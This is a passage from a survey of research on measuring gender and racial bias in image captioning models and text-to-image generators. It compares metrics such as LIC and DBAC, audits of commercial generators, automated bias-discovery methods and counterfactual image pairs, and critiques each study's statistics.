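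Equalizer made fewer gender errors, but gender was easier to predict from the other words in its captions, and its LIC score was the highest of the nine models. Hirota and colleagues suggest that training the model to get gender right also made it more likely to use words it associates with that gender. They show captions that describe men in suits and ties that weren't in the photographs. The co-occurrence formula would not have revealed this problem, because it rated Equalizer as slightly less biased than the standard model.

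The researchers also reran two captioners on photographs in which they had masked the person and the object most associated with that person's gender. The classifier's scores fell from 44 to 37 for one captioner and from 49 to 39 for the other, still far above 25. They conclude that the part of the captioner that writes the sentence produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene remained visible, so the captioners may have inferred gender from a setting such as a kitchen or a baseball field.

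All nine captioners had positive LIC scores for gender with the main classifier. With a classifier made by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on the captions, the lowest score dropped to −0.8, and Equalizer's score remained the highest. The scores for skin tone were also positive, though the classifiers were much worse at predicting skin tone than gender.

### Does the woman suggest the knife, or the knife the woman?

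*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) criticizes LIC for giving one number for two different faults. A model that writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often may be adding knives when it detects a woman, or choosing "woman" when it detects a knife. The researchers would fix the first fault by training on more pictures of women with other objects, and the second by training on more pictures of men with knives.

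Their measure, DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning), has a score for each direction. For gender to object, they mask the gender words and train a classifier to guess the gender, as in LIC, and then adjust the result for how common the object is in the captions. For object to gender, they mask the object ("a man with a BLANK") and train a classifier to guess it. They do this for the human and the model captions and compute:

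DBAC = (model bias − human bias) ÷ (model bias + human bias)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is multiplied by 100. DBAC also aligns the vocabularies differently from LIC. If the model used neither "tire" nor "diaper", LIC would turn both "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into "changing a BLANK", which removes a clue about gender from the human captions. DBAC replaces a missing word with the closest one the model does use, such as "chair" for "seat". Using this substitution in LIC raised the human captions' score by about 4% on average, so LIC's original method probably exaggerates amplification somewhat.

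In one of two tests of the measures, Nair and colleagues chose human captions in which women and men appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. For beds, 30 of the 50 captions about men used "lay" and 20 used "sit", and the split was reversed for women. They then widened the split in steps to 45 and 5. Two measures that only count genders and objects showed no bias at any step. The DBAC component rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89, where 0.5 means no bias. LIC's component stayed above 0.5, but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 before ending at 0.72.

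In the second test, BLIP, a captioning model, described each photograph as more and more of the person was covered. With less of the person visible, BLIP had to base the gender word more on the surroundings, so a measure of bias from object to gender should rise.

| | Original | Person partly covered | Person covered | Whole box around person covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for gender from outside the person | 67% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
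| DBAC, object to gender | 9.98 | 17.32 | 28.75 | 33.42 |
| LIC | 11.26 | 8.95 | 10.78 | 0.14 |
| DPA, object to gender | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.63 |
| BA→, object to gender | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.08 |

DBAC rose at every step and LIC did not, but LIC's fall may not be a failure. LIC measures how much a caption reveals about the person's real gender, and a caption can reveal less when the person isn't visible to the captioner.

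Nair and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that DBAC is the only reliable measure of bias amplification in captions. DPA and BA→, the two measures that failed the verb test, also rose at every step of the masking test for gender. When the researchers repeated the test for race, only DBAC rose at every step, though BA→ also ended higher than it began.

The researchers calculate the score from gender to object by replacing the probability of a whole caption with the probability of its object word. This assumes that the other words contain almost no information about gender, and the researchers acknowledge that DBAC may be too high or too low if that assumption is wrong. In the verb test, the other words contained all the information about gender. The test therefore shows that the classifier can detect such clues, as LIC's can, but not that the adjusted score measures them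 correctly.

The scores also depend on the kind of classifier. Nair and colleagues report that DBAC varied much less than LIC across classifiers of the same kind. But DBAC could change sign between kinds, which differ in their text encoder, the part of the classifier that processes the caption. Equalizer's score was positive with all six encoders they trained from scratch and negative with all four pretrained ones. BLIP's starting score is also uncertain, because the main results list it as 9.98 but the appendix gives the equivalent of −9.98 for the same encoder.

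Those cautions apply to the main results, which cover 13 captioners. Every score from gender to object was negative, so the models linked gender to objects less strongly than people did. Eight of the scores from object to gender were positive. Three of the models (LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence) weren't trained on COCO's captions, so their scores measure how they differ from COCO's human captions, not amplification. All three scored below zero from object to gender, so eight of the ten COCO-trained models amplified bias in that direction.

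The results for Equalizer partly fit what Hirota and colleagues found. Its score from gender to object was −9, compared with −44 for an ordinary captioner of the same design, so gender influenced its choice of objects more. However, the ordinary captioner had not received Equalizer's extra training. When Nair and colleagues calculated LIC for the same two models, Equalizer scored higher with three of the six encoders trained from scratch and lower with the other three. The finding that Equalizer increased bias in the rest of the sentence is plausible but less certain than the original table suggests.

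*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes another measure, ImageCaptioner², which gives the classifier the image as well as the caption. It compares how accurately the classifier guesses the person's gender or race with model captions and with human ones. Nair and colleagues object that the measure assumes a photograph with the person masked contains no clues to gender or race, which earlier research had disproved. The score may therefore mix bias in the photographs with bias in the captions.

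### Naming a gender that nobody can see

All of these measures use photographs in which the person's gender seems clear. COCO also has 3,410 photographs in which labellers couldn't tell the person's gender, for example because the person faces away or something blocks the view. A caption that says "man" or "woman" for one of these photographs adds something the picture doesn't show, and researchers can establish this without a human caption.

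*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used half of these photographs to set up its method for reducing bias and the other half to test it. The paper counted how often two versions of LLaVA, a widely used open VLM, wrote a gendered word. It also counted gendered words for photographs in which gender was clear, because a captioner could otherwise get a perfect score by calling everyone "a person".

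| | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 36% | 80% | 16% | 73% |
| First instruction to avoid guessing | 22% | 62% | 8% | 49% |
| Second instruction to avoid guessing | 16% | 55% | 7% | 39% |
| BioPro | 23% | 69% | 12% | 64% |
| LIBRA | 64% | 90% | 69% | 93% |

LLaVA-1.5 named a gender in its captions for more than a third of the photographs that didn't show one. For example, it called a skateboarder of unclear gender "a young man". Telling the models not to guess worked well, but it also made them drop many gendered words that the photographs supported. BioPro, which removes gender information from the model's internal representation of some pictures, had a smaller effect both on photographs that showed a gender and on those that didn't. LIBRA, an earlier method meant to reduce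 gender bias in captions, made the guessing much worse.

The rates in the table don't distinguish "man" from "woman", so they can't show whether the models output "man" more often. Burns and colleagues tested that on photographs with the people masked. Even Equalizer produced about two captions mentioning men for every one mentioning women, and the standard captioner produced more than three.

People also add details that a photograph doesn't show. Burns and colleagues noticed that COCO's caption writers sometimes named a gender they couldn't have seen, for example by calling a heavily bundled snowboarder a man. If a model learned this habit from those captions, its own captions would seem accurate when compared with them, even though the photograph doesn't show the person's gender.

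### Recent multimodal models

Gender errors in captions have become much rarer, at least for easy photographs. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on 2,130 COCO photographs of one person each, half of them women. For every model, the error rates for men and women differed by no more than 2 percentage points. The gap was 30 points for the standard captioner in 2018, though on a different test set. Both tests count neutral captions as correct, so a model could close the gap by avoiding gender words.

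Three of the models leaned towards a different gender on a second set of photographs, and the researchers warn against judging a model by one dataset. The warning is sensible, but these reversals are weak evidence for it. The second set had 119 photographs of each gender, and each of the three models had a gap of 0.84 points there, which is the difference that one extra error makes.

Xiang and colleagues also found much stronger evidence of bias with a different task. They gave the models photographs of people at work and the start of a phrase, such as "the doctor and", then checked whether "his" or "her" was the likelier next word. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 28 percentage points higher for women, while Phi-3.5-vision had one 13 points higher for men. When these two models captioned COCO photographs, each had a gap of less than 0.1 points. The forced guesses about faceless workers produced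 a similar contrast.

Users can show a VLM a few captioned photographs before asking it to describe a new one, and the choice of examples also affects its errors. When the researchers used eight examples that showed only men, five of the six models shifted towards making more errors on women in the COCO photographs. Examples that showed only women shifted four of the six the other way. The effects on captions were small, but the usual quality scores barely changed in response. This is a problem in practice because, although Berger and colleagues found 71 automatic measures in 314 papers on captioning, most of the papers relied on the same five, all of which score a caption by its similarity to human ones.

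Other audits look beyond gender words. Girrbach and colleagues had a model caption people in their web collection of 400 million image-text pairs, then searched the captions for words related to crime. Such words were rare, but nearly three times as common in captions of men as in captions of women. Some were harmless, such as those that appeared as text in the picture. The researchers judged the captions safe overall and said it was hard to separate bias in the data from bias in the model. The count alone can't rule out that more of the men were in pictures that did involve crime.

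### Human captions as a biased reference

Amplification scores use human captions as the baseline, so they don't count bias already present in those captions. A captioner that copied COCO's caption writers perfectly would have a LIC score of zero but would still mention race 18 times as often for Black people as for white people. A captioner that never mentioned race would avoid this disparity but would match the human captions slightly less well.

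The photograph is a better reference for errors and additions than for omissions and choice of words, which researchers have to study by comparing groups of people. These groups appear in different kinds of photograph. Dora Zhao and colleagues found that people with lighter skin appeared more with indoor objects, and people with darker skin more with vehicles and outdoor objects. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appeared with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, although the collection had only about 7 times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people. If a captioner mentions roads more often for people with darker skin, it may be describing the photographs correctly.

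Matching photographs by content reduces this problem but leaves far fewer photographs. It cut Dora Zhao and colleagues' set from 10,969 to 876. The smallest groups are hard to study even without matching. If a captioner made errors on 10% of the 226 photographs of women with darker skin, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 4 percentage points. For men with lighter skin, who appear in more than 5,000 photographs, it would be less than 1 point.

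## Prompts compared with large sets of generated images

Corpus studies of captions depend on existing photographs, while researchers who study generators can request as many images as they can pay for. But these researchers have no original photograph or human caption to check each image against, so they compare the prompt with a whole set of images.

### The standard audit

Most audits of image generators follow the same steps:

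1. Write prompts that describe people without naming a gender or race, such as "a person working as a librarian".
2. Generate many images, either by repeating each prompt or by using many different prompts.
3. Label the perceived gender, race or age of the main person in each image, usually with software.
4. Calculate each group's share of the images.
5. Compare the shares with a reference, usually equal shares or workforce statistics.

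Three audits from 2023, led by Federico Bianchi, Sasha Luccioni and Jaemin Cho, set the pattern for comparing prompts with large sets of generated images. Gupta and Brown report that Luccioni's team covered about 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and white people. Bianchi's team also tried prompts about behaviour. According to Smith and colleagues, the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin.

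The choice of prompts can change the result. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) collected the shares of men that different teams had found in images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Most were between 58% and 71%, but one team had reported 28%. That team asked for "a person", while the others mostly asked for people with particular jobs or activities. Vice and colleagues attributed the low figure to the team's small sample of 50 images, but the difference in prompts is a more likely explanation. If 58% of a generator's people are men, a sample of 50 will include 14 or fewer men less than once in 10,000 tries.

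### Thirteen generators and 75 jobs

For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) prompted 13 commercial image generators in summer 2025 to draw a person in each of 75 jobs, once per job. A language model then classified whether the person in each image was a man. Two Amazon generators refused a total of ten prompts, which left 965 images.

| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce |
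|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 49.8% |

The generators exaggerated the male majority in stereotypically male jobs by 12 percentage points. In jobs with no stereotype, they turned an even split between men and women into two-thirds men.

In Contreras's figures, images of stereotypically female jobs included slightly more men than the workforce does, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that generators amplify stereotypes in general. The paper's text reports 5.6 points fewer men, but it seems to have reversed the sign. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

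The generators varied widely. Men made up 73% of the people drawn by Recraft V3 and 47% of those drawn by Runway's Gen-4. But the overall share can hide a strong stereotype. Gen-4 drew men for 96% of the stereotypically male jobs and 4% of the stereotypically female ones, which put its overall share close to half. Amazon's Nova Canvas had a similar overall share, 49%, but its figures for the two types of job were 64% and 38%. Each of these percentages comes from about 25 images, so the margin of error can be as large as 20 points.

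### A person, someone, a human being

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, published in February 2026, used only four prompts but repeated each one 400 times in each of two generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each prompt was a general term for a person with the word "photorealistic" added.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
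| A human being | 99% | 14% |
| An individual | 92% | 10% |
| A person | 64% | 1% |
| Someone | 28% | 1% |
| All four | 71% | 6% |

An audit of GPT Image 1.5 that used only "someone" would have found a large majority of women, while one that used only "a human being" would have found almost none, even though most people would treat the two phrases as interchangeable. Averaging the two generators is also misleading, because the result, 62% women, describes neither of them.

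The two generators' results were much more similar for race. Software classified 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT's. Even so, the people in Gemini's images had darker skin on average. The paper suggests that this is partly because Gemini drew mostly women and often gave them blush or warm-toned make-up, which affects measured skin colour. Measuring skin tone alone might therefore have made Gemini's images seem more racially varied than they were.

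### Do newer versions improve?

A September 2026 study by Gupta and Brown compared four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Each version generated images of 20 jobs, with five prompt wordings per job and 20 images per wording.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all jobs | 77% | 77% | 81% | 70% |
| Average distance from equal shares | 28.9 points | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
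| Average shortfall of women compared with the workforce | 27.1 points | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |

SDXL, which many products use, was the most skewed by every measure. The newest version was no closer to equal shares than the oldest, but it was clearly closer to the shares in the workforce.

The improvement was limited to jobs that mostly women hold, where the share of men fell from 66% with SDXL to 45% with SD 3 Medium. A version that generates more female nurses gets closer to the workforce's gender split but can move further from an even one. For jobs that mostly men hold, the paper's averages imply that women made up only about 5% of the images in every version, compared with about 20% of the workforce. Men's share of pilots rose to 98%. White people's share of all the images also rose slightly, from 57% with the oldest version to 62% with the newest.

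Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. The share of men for a job typically varied between wordings by 9.6 percentage points with SD 1.5 and by 13.3 points with SD 3 Medium. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a variation of roughly 8 or 9 points, so the variation measured for SD 1.5, the oldest version, could be mostly noise.

### Men everywhere, or men in men's jobs

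Across the four versions of Stable Diffusion, 58% of the people shown in stereotypically female jobs were men, compared with 22.5% in Contreras's audit of commercial generators. The job lists and prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a generator can favour either one group whatever the prompt or different groups for different prompts.

In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the first kind "ignorance" and the second "discrimination". They distinguish the two using pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor". Over-representing white people for both prompts counts as ignorance, while over-representing them for "rich" and under-representing them for "poor" counts as discrimination. On a scale where 50 is an even mixture and 100 is pure discrimination, all eight open generators they tested scored between 62 and 66. PixArt's images for "an attractive person" showed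 only young white people.

The overall bias score is harder to interpret. It measures how closely the shares in the images match those in a reference. The eight generators scored 82 to 89 out of 100, but the formula is lenient. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, a generator that drew only men would still score 85 on gender.

### Storyboards and comics

Nearly all of these audits use single realistic pictures. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format affects bias. Their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describe two people and leave open which of them fits a trait. One prompt, for example, doesn't specify whether a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. Six generators turned each prompt into a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labelled each output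 as following the stereotype, contradicting it or staying neutral.

On average, 26% of the photographs from the four commercial generators followed the stereotype. The share was about 10 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18 points higher in comics. The two open generators almost always produced neutral pictures, mainly because they didn't follow the prompts well.

The researchers conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. The share of stereotyped outputs did rise in both languages, and by more for English prompts than for Korean ones, but this doesn't show that the generators leaned further towards the stereotype. A photograph can show two people side by side without indicating which one failed to help, while a comic usually has to tell the story. Google's Nano Banana 2 gave neutral photographs for 72% of the English prompts, but neutral comics for only 19%. With fewer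 neutral outputs, the other two categories both had room to grow. The published percentages imply these totals for comics from the four commercial generators:

| | Followed the stereotype | Contradicted it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Korean prompts | 46% | 34% | 19% |

Of the comics that pointed to one person, only about half of the English ones and a little under 60% of the Korean ones pointed to the stereotyped person.

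The labels don't capture everything in a story. The pictures showed confusion or incompetence when the truck driver failed to help, but a busy schedule when the optometrist failed. The optometrist's story would be labeled as contradicting the stereotype, even though it gives the optometrist a better excuse than the truck driver had.

### Letting a model propose what to check

The standard audit can only find skews in the attributes that researchers decided to label. In *OpenBias* (2024), D'Incà and colleagues instead had a language model suggest what might be skewed. The method works as follows:

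1. Give the language model a caption that will serve as a prompt, and ask it for possible biases. For "a picture of a doctor", it might suggest gender and age.
2. For each suggestion, have it write a question with a list of answers, such as "What is the gender of the doctor?" with "male" and "female". It also records whether the prompt already settles the question.
3. Repeat this for a large collection of captions, merge suggestions that share most of their answers, and drop those that arose from fewer than 30 captions.
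4. Generate images from the captions.
5. Put the questions to a visual question-answering model, which answers questions about pictures. It can answer "unknown".
6. Score how unevenly the answers are distributed.

D'Incà and colleagues applied this method to three versions of Stable Diffusion and found skews that few people would have thought to look for, including in laptop brands, cake types and the size of waves. Most of the beds, for example, were double beds. They also found more familiar skews, such as the two older versions consistently generating children with lighter skin.

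They also compared their gender scores for 36 jobs with earlier results, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all one gender). They describe the average difference of 0.20 as high agreement, which seems generous. The scores for nurses were close, at 0.94 and 0.99, but those for cooks were 0.00 and 0.82. Those for doctors were 0.23 and 0.78, which means that about 62% of the doctors had the same gender in one set of results and 89% in the other. So even for a well-known kind of skew, one method could show a mild skew and the other a severe one.

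The method can find only skews that the language model suggests and the question-answering model can recognise. On race, the question-answering model's answers matched those of a specialised face classifier only 56% of the time. *AutoDebias* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that *OpenBias* detected 31% of the biases in its test and that its own method detected 92%. The test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which *OpenBias* was not designed to detect. *TIBET* (2024) also identifies possible biases automatically, but for any single prompt rather than for a collection of captions.

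### Comparing the range of images with the range of meanings

Cohen and colleagues point out that questions written from the prompt alone can miss the point. For "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", *OpenBias* asked about the person's gender, activity and age, but the images showed no person. It also asked about the type of food, which the prompt had already specified. Their own method, MineTheGap, doesn't ask about particular attributes. It compares the range of the images with the range of things the prompt could mean:

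1. A language model writes 15 variations of the prompt. For "a photo of a nurse", they might specify different genders, races, picture styles and surroundings.
2. The generator draws 15 images from the original prompt.
3. CLIP, a model that places texts and images on a common scale, measures the similarity of every variation to every image.
4. For each variation, the method finds the most similar image and records how similar it is. It then takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 values. If this is low, several possible meanings have no matching image.
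5. For each image, it finds the most similar variation, and again takes the fourth-lowest value. If this is low, several images show something that none of the variations describe.
6. It averages the two results and divides by the average similarity of all the pairs, so that different prompts are comparable.

A lower result means more bias. The method also searches for prompts with low results. It starts with 15 prompts, keeps the five with the lowest results, has the language model alter each one in two ways and adds five random prompts. It then repeats the process with the new 15.

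This search found that FLUX.1 Schnell, an open generator, drew only men for a prompt about a scientist and always put a playing dog on grass. Settings, such as the grass, were the most common kind of gap in all four generators tested. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew nearly all its nurses in black and white. The generators could usually draw the missing variation when the researchers added it to the prompt, so the narrow range wasn't due to a lack of ability. In all but a few of the 40 comparisons in a user study, most participants judged images from the search's prompts to be more biased than images from random prompts.

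Cohen and colleagues also checked whether their score ranked jobs in the same order as the gender imbalance in the US workforce. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.68 for the method Luccioni's team had used in 2023 and 0.64 for *OpenBias*. But their score's correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when they replaced CLIP with similar models, so its advantage depends on using CLIP. The check also shows only that the score finds jobs with an imbalanced workforce, which aren't necessarily the jobs with the most imbalanced images.

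The score measures the range of groups that appear in a set of images, not each group's share of the set. A set of 14 male scientists and one female scientist could score well on gender because it includes both genders, although it would count as heavily skewed in a standard audit.

### Captioning the output

Another way to avoid fixing the attributes in advance is to caption the generated image and compare the caption with the prompt. Vice and colleagues did this with BLIP, one of the captioning models in the previous section. Their program reduces the prompt and the caption to lists of significant words, treats synonyms as the same word and calculates:

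mismatch = 1 − (words in both lists ÷ words in either list)

Suppose the prompt contains "person", "dog" and "park", and the caption contains "person", "dog" and "frisbee". They share two of the four distinct words, so the mismatch is 0.5. The image seems to be missing the park and to include a frisbee that wasn't in the prompt.

To test the measure, the researchers trained generators to insert brands, such as McDonald's in pictures of burgers. On prompts about burgers, coffee and drinks, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a mismatch of 0.73. The mismatch was 0.85 for a version that inserted the brands when a prompt mentioned one of these products, and 0.91 for a more extreme version. Captions of the burger pictures from the first altered version mentioned McDonald's 933 times, while captions of the original generator's pictures never did. So the method can reveal a large addition that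 nobody had listed in advance.

The mismatch of an ordinary generator is much harder to interpret. Prompts from COCO gave mismatches of 0.72 to 0.74 for the four unaltered generators. The same comparison between COCO's real photographs and their captions gave 0.75. The generated images thus differed from their prompts about as much as real photographs differ from accurate descriptions. Most of the mismatch probably arises because any two short descriptions of a scene mention different things. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applied the same measures to more than 100 generators, so its scores have the same limitation.

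Counting particular words is more informative. None of the prompts in the researchers' general test specified a gender, but 58% of the gendered results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were male, as were 78% of those for Kandinsky, another generator. The captioner may have mislabeled the gender of some of these people, since captioners also have gender biases.

### Prompts that go against the stereotype

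A user whose image generator shows only male movers can ask for a female one. Dai and colleagues used IMPLICIT-Bench, which they published in September 2026, to test how well this works. They took stereotypes from two human-written collections and turned each into three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves the attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one names the stereotyped attribute ("a man mover") and one names the opposite ("a woman mover"). Qwen-Image, an open generator, produced three images for each prompt. A VLM then labeled each image with one of the two attributes or "neither", without seeing the prompt.

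When the prompt left the attribute open, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. Because of how the researchers selected the scenes, these figures don't describe ordinary prompts. The results for the other prompts are more useful, especially when divided by how often the open prompt had produced the stereotype:

| Open-prompt images showing the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite | Images showing the stereotype when asked for the opposite |
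|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | about 38% | about 38% | 3% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 81% | about 53% | not given |
| All 3 | 97% | 54% | 31% |

As the generator's default grew stronger, the gap in success rates between requests for the stereotype and requests for its opposite grew from zero to 43 points. This was because requests for the stereotype succeeded more often, as expected when the generator would have drawn it anyway. Requests for the opposite didn't become less successful, but when they failed, the image usually showed the stereotype if the scene had a strong default and neither attribute if it had none.

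The researchers found a similar pattern when they used another VLM as the judge, when they generated new images and when they tested Stable Diffusion 3. With Stable Diffusion 3, the gap reached 59 points, and 48% of the images in the strongest group showed the stereotype despite a request for the opposite. Dai and colleagues tested the newer commercial generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 only on the open prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how often those generators ignore such requests.

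Some attributes are also hard to show in an image. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, the judge answered "neither" for more than 70% of the open-prompt images. A low rate of stereotypes in these categories could mean only that the attributes weren't visible.

Dai and colleagues tried to reduce the default by having a language model rewrite the open prompts. They scored the results from 0 to 100 for matching the prompt without showing the stereotype. Telling the language model which stereotype to avoid raised the score from 27 to 36. Without that information, rewriting slightly lowered the score because fewer images matched the original prompt.

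### Equal shares, the workforce or every possible meaning

Audits that agree on the images can still disagree about the verdict, because they measure skew against different references.

Supporters of equal shares are concerned with how images affect people's beliefs. Contreras argues that generators which over-represent men in engineering shape users' ideas of "who belongs in certain professions". On this view, copying an uneven workforce is part of the problem, and Contreras praises Nova Canvas for reducing the stereotyping found in labour statistics. Equal shares also provide a target for prompts such as "someone", for which no workforce exists. They are harder to apply to race, because the target depends on how many categories the researchers use.

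Gupta and Brown object to images that reflect old stereotypes instead of the people who hold the jobs today, so they compare images with the workforce and describe any difference as a deviation from reality. Luo and colleagues use workforce figures for more practical reasons. They cite evidence that the gender and age of people in each job are similar across developed economies, and US statistics cover many occupations. They call the figures "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets". They also say that, ethically, attributes such as sex and race should be statistically independent of occupation. No real workforce meets this ideal, so a generator that did would lose points on their benchmark.

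The workforce figure for "scientist" is as vague as the one for "cleaner". Women make up 48% of US scientists in the broad category that Gupta and Brown used, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

Cohen and colleagues start from the idea that a user who leaves details out of a prompt might reasonably want to see the options. Ideally, they would compare the images with what people expect from the prompt, but nobody can observe that directly, so they use a language model's variations as a substitute. This reference works for dogs and violets as well as for people, and nobody has to decide in advance which attributes matter. But the language model may itself be biased, as they acknowledge, and the reference doesn't specify how often each option should appear.

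Smith and colleagues cite research showing that pictures changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are in real life. Both sides of the main dispute can use this finding. It supports using the workforce as the benchmark if the goal is for those beliefs to be accurate, and equal shares if the goal is to widen people's ideas of who could do a job.

Contreras's figures show how much the choice of reference matters. The last two columns of this table give the distance between a generator's share of men and each reference, averaged across the three types of job.

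| | Men, stereotypically male jobs | Men, stereotypically female jobs | Men, other jobs | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 50% | – | – |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 38% | 44% | 11 points | 14 points |
| Titan v2 | 75% | 20% | 60% | 22 points | 6 points |
| Imagen 4 | 96% | 16% | 44% | 29 points | 7 points |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 34 points | 13 points |
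| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 41 points | 24 points |

Of the 13 generators, Nova Canvas came closest to equal shares of men and women but was only sixth closest to the workforce, because it drew more women in men's jobs and more men in women's jobs than the workforce has. Amazon's Titan was closest to the workforce, though it refused nine of the 25 prompts for stereotypically male jobs, mostly those about people in authority. Recraft V3 was furthest from both references. The audit can't show how the generators would do against Cohen and colleagues' reference, because each generator drew each job only once.

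People who agree on a reference may still disagree about how closely a generator must match it. Smith and colleagues found that most audits name a reference without saying how far from it a generator may be before it fails. One audit that did set a limit found that only 8 of 43 jobs came within 5 percentage points of the US workforce. Such a rule requires large samples. When the true share is near 50%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 400 images for each job. Gupta and Brown generated about 100 per job, and Contreras generated one.

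## Experiments that change one attribute of the input

Even closely matched photographs of different people differ in more ways than who is in them. Researchers can reduce these other differences by creating their own inputs. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are alike except for one attribute, such as the race of the person shown. Because only that attribute changes, it is the cause of any consistent difference in the outputs across many pairs.

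*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) tested models that guess where a photograph was taken. In ordinary photographs, local people usually stand in front of local buildings, so a correct guess doesn't show whether the model relied on the people or the buildings. The researchers inserted people of seven perceived races into 329 real scenes. When the person's perceived race didn't fit the region, the models' accuracy at naming roughly the right continent fell by 16–47%. Part of that drop could come from the person covering some of the scene, but that can't explain why, for some groups, inserting a person who did fit the region raised accuracy.

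### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose researchers have 100 pairs of pictures of hospital workers. Each pair shows a woman and a man in the same scrubs, pose and corridor. A captioner describes all 200 pictures, and the researchers note which captions say "nurse". (The numbers are invented.)

| | Man's caption says "nurse" | Man's caption doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's caption says "nurse" | 30 | 18 |
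| Woman's caption doesn't | 4 | 48 |

In 78 pairs, the woman and the man get the same result, so those pairs give no sign of which way gender pushes the captioner. The other 22 pairs are discordant. If gender made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, and about 11 would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

(18 − 4)² ÷ (18 + 4) = 196 ÷ 22 ≈ 8.9

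Chance gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 only about 0.4% of the time. The other 78 pairs, in which both captions or neither used "nurse", don't affect the result. Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. The captioner wrote "nurse" for 48 women and 34 men, and the same totals from two unrelated sets of 100 photographs would give a statistic of only about 4.

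A VLM's output is often partly random, so the same picture can get "nurse" on one run and "doctor" on the next. If a model wrote "nurse" half the time for everyone, about 50 of the 100 pairs would be discordant even though gender had no effect. In roughly half of those, only the woman would be called a nurse, and in the rest only the man, so the test would rarely show a false bias. But these pairs could hide a small real effect. Running each picture ten times gives a rate instead of a yes or no, such as "nurse" in nine of ten runs for the woman and four of ten for the man. The sample size is still 100 pairs, because an oddity in one picture will affect all ten of its runs.

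### Pairs made with image generators

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, built an early set of this kind, called PAIRS, in mid-2023. They asked Midjourney, a commercial image generator, for 50 scenes, such as a person cooking dinner. For each scene, they used its "variation" command until they had four nearly identical pictures, one each with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They checked all 200 images by hand.

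Four open VLMs of the time were shown the images and asked each question three times. A fair model could either decline to answer or give the same answers for all four people.

- For 20 workplace scenes, the question offered two jobs, such as doctor or nurse. All four models chose the male-dominated job more often for men than for women.
- For 20 everyday scenes, five questions concerned status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three models rated white people higher, and two of the four models showed a statistically significant difference between the groups.
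- For 10 scenes that might involve a crime, such as a person opening a window, no model differed significantly between Black and white people.

With only ten scenes, the test could miss a moderate difference. The same scenes gave more worrying results when the researchers asked the models for descriptions and stories. One model, mPLUG-Owl, mentioned a nonexistent gun when shown Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask. When the picture showed someone in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. Gender therefore seems to explain part of the difference between the Black man and the white woman. Each group also had only one picture per scene.

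The paper also contrasts a story about a Black runner who grew up poor with one about a white runner whose parents were successful in business. The Black runner is a man and the white runner is a woman, so the contrast can't show which attribute mattered.

*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) automated the production of such images. The researchers used Stable Diffusion with a technique that keeps most of the picture the same while part of the prompt changes. They generated more images than they needed and filtered them, leaving 171,000 images grouped into sets. A typical set shows a worker in 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Other sets vary age, body type or tattoos.

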